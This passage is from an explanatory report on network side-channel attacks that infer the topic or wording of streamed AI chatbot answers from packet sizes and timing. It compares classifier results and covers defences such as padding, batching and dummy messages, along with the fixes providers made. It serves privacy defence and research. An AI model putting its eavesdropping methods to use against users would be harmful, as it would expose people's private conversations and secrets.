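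The attacks on AI services are largely untested when the same connection carries other activity. AgentPrint's developers assumed that the user talks to one agent at a time and that the observer can separate that traffic from other browsing. Two conversations with the same service could overlap, as page loads do, and an overlapping second page ruined the classifiers' accuracy in the 2014 Tor experiments. Some extra traffic helps the observer, though. AgentPrint's F1 score rose from 0.824 to 0.866 when it could also use connections to other companies' servers, such as those that load images or open a link in the answer.

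### Long conversations, hidden reasoning and tools

McDonald and Bar Or tested single questions but expect longer conversations to reveal more. Carlini and Nasr's results on open-source systems support this, since under some conditions several exchanges were enough to distinguish medical from programming conversations almost every time. McDonald and Bar Or also suggest that an observer could gain confidence by watching one person's conversations over time, but this works only if false alarms are independent. Someone who often asks about tax law, for example, might set off the same false alarm each time, as Perry warned about similar web pages.

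Recovering the wording becomes harder as answers get longer. NetEcho's errors accumulated, and its main similarity scores cover at most 300 tokens.

Many newer models reason before they answer, and some services hide this reasoning from the user. The one relevant result suggests that hiding it does not protect the answer. McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. Its packet sizes alone gave a score of 98.9%, while timing alone gave at most 64.6%. None of these studies separately measured what the length of the pause before the answer reveals.

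Tool use can also expose which websites an agent visits, as ordinary browsing does. The agents in the AgentPrint study ran their tools on OpenAI's servers, so the observer saw only the resulting pauses and bursts in traffic. But an agent running on the user's own computer visits websites over the user's connection. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers an observer who sees which sites such an agent visits and the size and timing of the traffic, and finds that these patterns can expose the user's prompts and personal traits.

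### Reaching an AI service through Tor or a VPN

Tor would hide the server address and the exact sizes, which are the observer's two main advantages. Timing would remain, but classifiers using timing alone never scored above 85.4% for any of McDonald and Bar Or's 28 models, and Tor adds delays that vary from one circuit to the next. Walsh and colleagues' work on Vimeo gives an idea of how much Tor might help: at 90% recall, their best classifiers raised about 260 times as many false alarms over Tor as over HTTPS. None of the four studies made this comparison for AI conversations.

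An ordinary VPN would probably help less. It hides the service's address from the internet provider and mixes the conversation with the user's other traffic, but it does not normally conceal packet sizes. Björklund and Duvignau identified nearly every video stream sent through a VPN. AI messages are much smaller than video segments, so other traffic might obscure them more easily, but this is also untested.

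## Defences for streamed AI responses

AI services reveal so much because of how they send their answers, and a provider can change that without altering TLS or asking users to install anything. Tor's developers have not found a strong defence with low enough overhead to give to every user. Several AI providers have already added a defence with very little overhead, but researchers disagree about how much it hides.

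### Four ways to disguise an answer

In the earlier example, a service streams the sentence "I need more details about your rash." as eight messages, which contain 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters of text.

Random padding adds filler of random length to each message, so a message with five characters of text may look longer than one with eight. It doesn't change the number of messages or their timing. Small differences in length can also add up over a long answer. Suppose each message carries one token and between 0 and 36 characters of filler, and one topic's tokens average half a character longer than another's. The filler hides that difference in any single message. Over 1,000 messages, however, the difference totals 500 characters, while the total amount of filler typically varies by only about 340.

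Token batching sends several tokens together. In batches of four, the example sentence becomes two messages with 19 and 17 characters of text. The observer gets two totals instead of eight lengths, and one time gap instead of seven. The user sees the text arrive in larger chunks.

A service can also inject dummy messages of realistic size at random times. This doesn't delay the real tokens, and an observer can't easily tell which messages carry text. The real sizes and times are still present in the traffic, however, so a classifier may learn to pick them out. The main drawback is that the service has to send more data.

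The most thorough of these methods is to send the whole answer at once, after the model has finished, which hides the length of each token and the gaps between them. The total size and response time remain visible. McDonald and Bar Or describe a study by Tianchen Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie that used response time to estimate the number of tokens, which can reveal the target language of a translation. The delay is also unpleasant for users. The ten models in Pouryousef and colleagues' 2026 benchmark typically sent a piece of text every 19 to 52 milliseconds, so if each piece were one token, a 500-token answer would take about 10 to 26 seconds to appear.

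### How well the defences worked

McDonald and Bar Or tested the first three methods on GPT-4o mini. For padding, they recorded traffic from Microsoft's version of the model with and without Microsoft's padding. They simulated the other two methods on traffic recorded from OpenAI's version. The table gives AUPRC scores.

| Defence | Whose version | Score without the defence | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
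| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy messages | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The study reports reductions of 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, but this comparison used GPT-4o mini, chosen because it was both highly vulnerable and unusually resistant to the defences. For most of the other models tested, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. The researchers could not explain why GPT-4o mini was different.

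Dummy messages also gave uneven results. When the classifier used only packet sizes, they lowered its score from 90.0% to 72.1% for xAI's Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Adding dummy messages typically required two to three times the normal traffic.

Batching looked less effective on services that already grouped their tokens than it did in the simulations. The attack still scored about 99% on Alibaba's two Qwen models, for example. McDonald and Bar Or think such services probably group tokens for engineering reasons, not for privacy. A provider would therefore need to test its own traffic before relying on a particular batch size.

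Wei and colleagues tested padding and batching against their own attack, which guesses which of 50 listed questions a patient asked. Combining the output of 20 rounds of speculative decoding into each message cut accuracy from 65% to 9% for LADE and from 49% to 11% for BiLD, but only from 100% to 52% for REST, which has the most distinctive drafting pattern. Adding up to 48 random bytes per message worked better, reducing accuracy to near chance for LADE and BiLD and to 27% for REST. Padding every message to 1,024 bytes reduced accuracy to chance. Because the attack relied on packet sizes, this result does not rule out an attack based on timing.

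Wei and colleagues put the overhead of random padding at five to eight times the original data, and that of fixed-size padding at 230 times. These figures count only the text, which is a small part of each message. In the NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API sent about 264 bytes of other information with each token. Random padding of up to 48 bytes averages 24, which would enlarge such a message by about 9%. Even with fixed-size padding, 500 messages would total roughly 600 kilobytes, about the size of a small web page.

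### What a score of 92.9% means

McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably leaves no practical risk from current techniques, though they warn that better attacks could change this. Microsoft drew the same conclusion about its own fix when it announced the research. The same score can come with very different numbers of false alarms, so a score of 92.9% may not contradict that view, even though it looks too high to support it.

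In the earlier results for undefended traffic, a small difference in the classifier's score came with a large difference in false alarms. The classifier scored 98.6% on OpenAI's version of GPT-4o mini and apparently raised no false alarms at 50% recall. It scored 93.4% on Microsoft's version, but with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the target topic, its projected precision at 50% recall was 0.4%, or one correct alarm in about 250. That implies a false-positive rate of about 1.2%.

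An observer searching a whole population could do little with such a classifier. But if one in eleven conversations were on the topic, about 80% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The classifier might therefore still be useful to an observer watching a small group that often discusses the topic.

This is only a rough guide to the padded traffic, because McDonald and Bar Or did not publish false-positive rates for it. The scores from the two experiments are also not directly comparable. The same type of classifier scored 91.3% on Microsoft's version without padding in the main tests, but 92.9% with padding in the later test. The mix of conversations probably differed, which affects AUPRC. The drop of about 4.6 points within the padding test is more informative than the 92.9% score.

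A stronger attack might also reverse some of that drop. The padding test used LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. In the main tests, a classifier based on a language model did better than LightGBM on the same service, and it improved markedly with more training data in a separate experiment with GPT-4o.

Padding gives better protection against attempts to recover the wording of an answer, because Weiss and colleagues' method depends on the length of every token, which padding obscures. In a podcast interview in December 2025, McDonald and Bar Or discussed a related danger for programmers who leave passwords in code they share with a chatbot. McDonald expected the existing method to struggle with a random password, but thought token lengths might narrow the possibilities enough for someone to guess it. A password made of ordinary words would be more exposed.

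### What providers have changed

Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, acted first, after Weiss and colleagues contacted it. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) explains that the company added a field of random length to every streamed message, which required no changes to customers' programs. The company also padded answers that pass through its AI Gateway, a service that relays traffic from other companies' models. When its engineers tried the attack, accuracy varied greatly between models and answers, but they considered the risk worth removing.

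McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November to give them time to respond.

| Provider | Date of fix | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | March 2024 | Random text in a field called "p" |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Random text in a field called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not published with the disclosure |
| Mistral | September 2025 | A field called "p", with a similar effect |
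| Microsoft | October 2025 | The same method as OpenAI |

Some other providers declined to make changes, and several never answered despite repeated messages. McDonald and Bar Or do not name these providers. They do not credit Anthropic, Google or Amazon with a fix, but the Claude and Gemini chatbots already had full protection in the NetEcho study, published in October 2025.

The same paper describes OpenAI's API as unpadded, but OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* lists padding as a default that developers can switch off to save bandwidth if they trust the network. Zhang and colleagues may have collected their traffic before the August change.

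They also found that a model provider cannot by itself protect users of the many chatbots that other companies build on its model. The chatbot company's server receives the padded messages, extracts the text and often passes it to the user one token at a time. The padding therefore protects only the connection between the two companies. Padding from Cloudflare's gateway likewise does not protect the connection to the user when a customer's server sits in between. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, has no built-in support for padding streamed answers, so each developer would have to add it.

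The 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues did not measure whether the fixes work against newer classifiers. They ran their own models without padding or batching, and listed both for future research.

### Warnings from Tor

Random padding for AI answers resembles FRONT, a Tor defence that adds random noise to traffic. A newer classifier almost completely defeated FRONT. An attacker could likewise collect padded answers by using the AI service, then train a classifier on them. Nobody has published a comparable test of the padding that AI providers use.

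Tor researchers also found that a defence can hide one feature of the traffic and leave others intact. Pouryousef and colleagues tested how much each kind of feature helps identify which of ten models wrote an answer. Accuracy did not fall when they removed either the packet-size or the timing measurements, but it fell from 95.7% to 86.3% when they removed the burst measurements. They conclude that a defence that hides only packet sizes or only timing would leave the main signal exposed.

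The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because padding would also alter the bursts. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂10, or about 3.32 bits. The researchers estimate that the number of bytes in each burst supplies 3.02 of those bits, but random padding changes the byte counts. The gaps between packets better indicate what an observer could still learn if padding hid sizes completely. This timing alone supplied an estimated 1.68 bits and identified the model 59.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It identified the type of prompt 55.4% of the time, compared with 67.4% for timing and sizes together.

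Pouryousef and colleagues also suggest rewording prompts or varying the model's temperature as light defences. They tested both against a classifier trained on traffic without those changes. Several Tor defences looked strong under the same conditions but failed when researchers retrained the attack.

### Why the costs are lower than Tor's

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Wiretapping LLMs*, found that defences for AI services still trade security against bandwidth and the speed at which text appears. But much stronger protection is practical for AI providers than for Tor.

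An AI provider controls the server that produces the traffic, so it can protect every direct user with one update and pay for the extra data itself. Tor's padding, by contrast, uses capacity that volunteers donate, and both the relays and the user's software must support it. Most web pages are also hundreds of times larger than the text of a 500-token answer, which is a little over two kilobytes at about 4.5 characters per token.

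Short delays slow a streamed AI answer less than they slow a web page. When a web page loads, an early delay also postpones the browser's later requests. An AI answer travels in one direction, and the model keeps generating text while the server holds back a few words. At the speeds in the 2026 benchmark, batches of ten tokens would arrive every 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and the answer would finish at about the same time as it would without batching.

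In the podcast interview, McDonald recommended combining batches of about ten tokens with random padding, which he called "extremely cheap". He expected users to notice no difference. McDonald and Bar Or's paper does not report a test of the two together, so it is uncertain how much protection the combination gives. Bar Or preferred not to stream at all when nobody is waiting to read the text, for example when a program is labelling photographs.

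Sending messages of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more. McDonald and Bar Or tested dummy messages instead because a constant rate can delay the text. A constant rate would use modest bandwidth for a chatbot, since one 1,024-byte message every 50 milliseconds uses about 20 kilobytes a second. An observer could still see how long the answer lasted unless the service also rounded up its length, as Tamaraw does for web pages.

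Agents are harder to protect because the timing of their actions can reveal the task even when message sizes are hidden. The AI provider's padding also doesn't protect traffic to websites that an agent visits from the user's computer.
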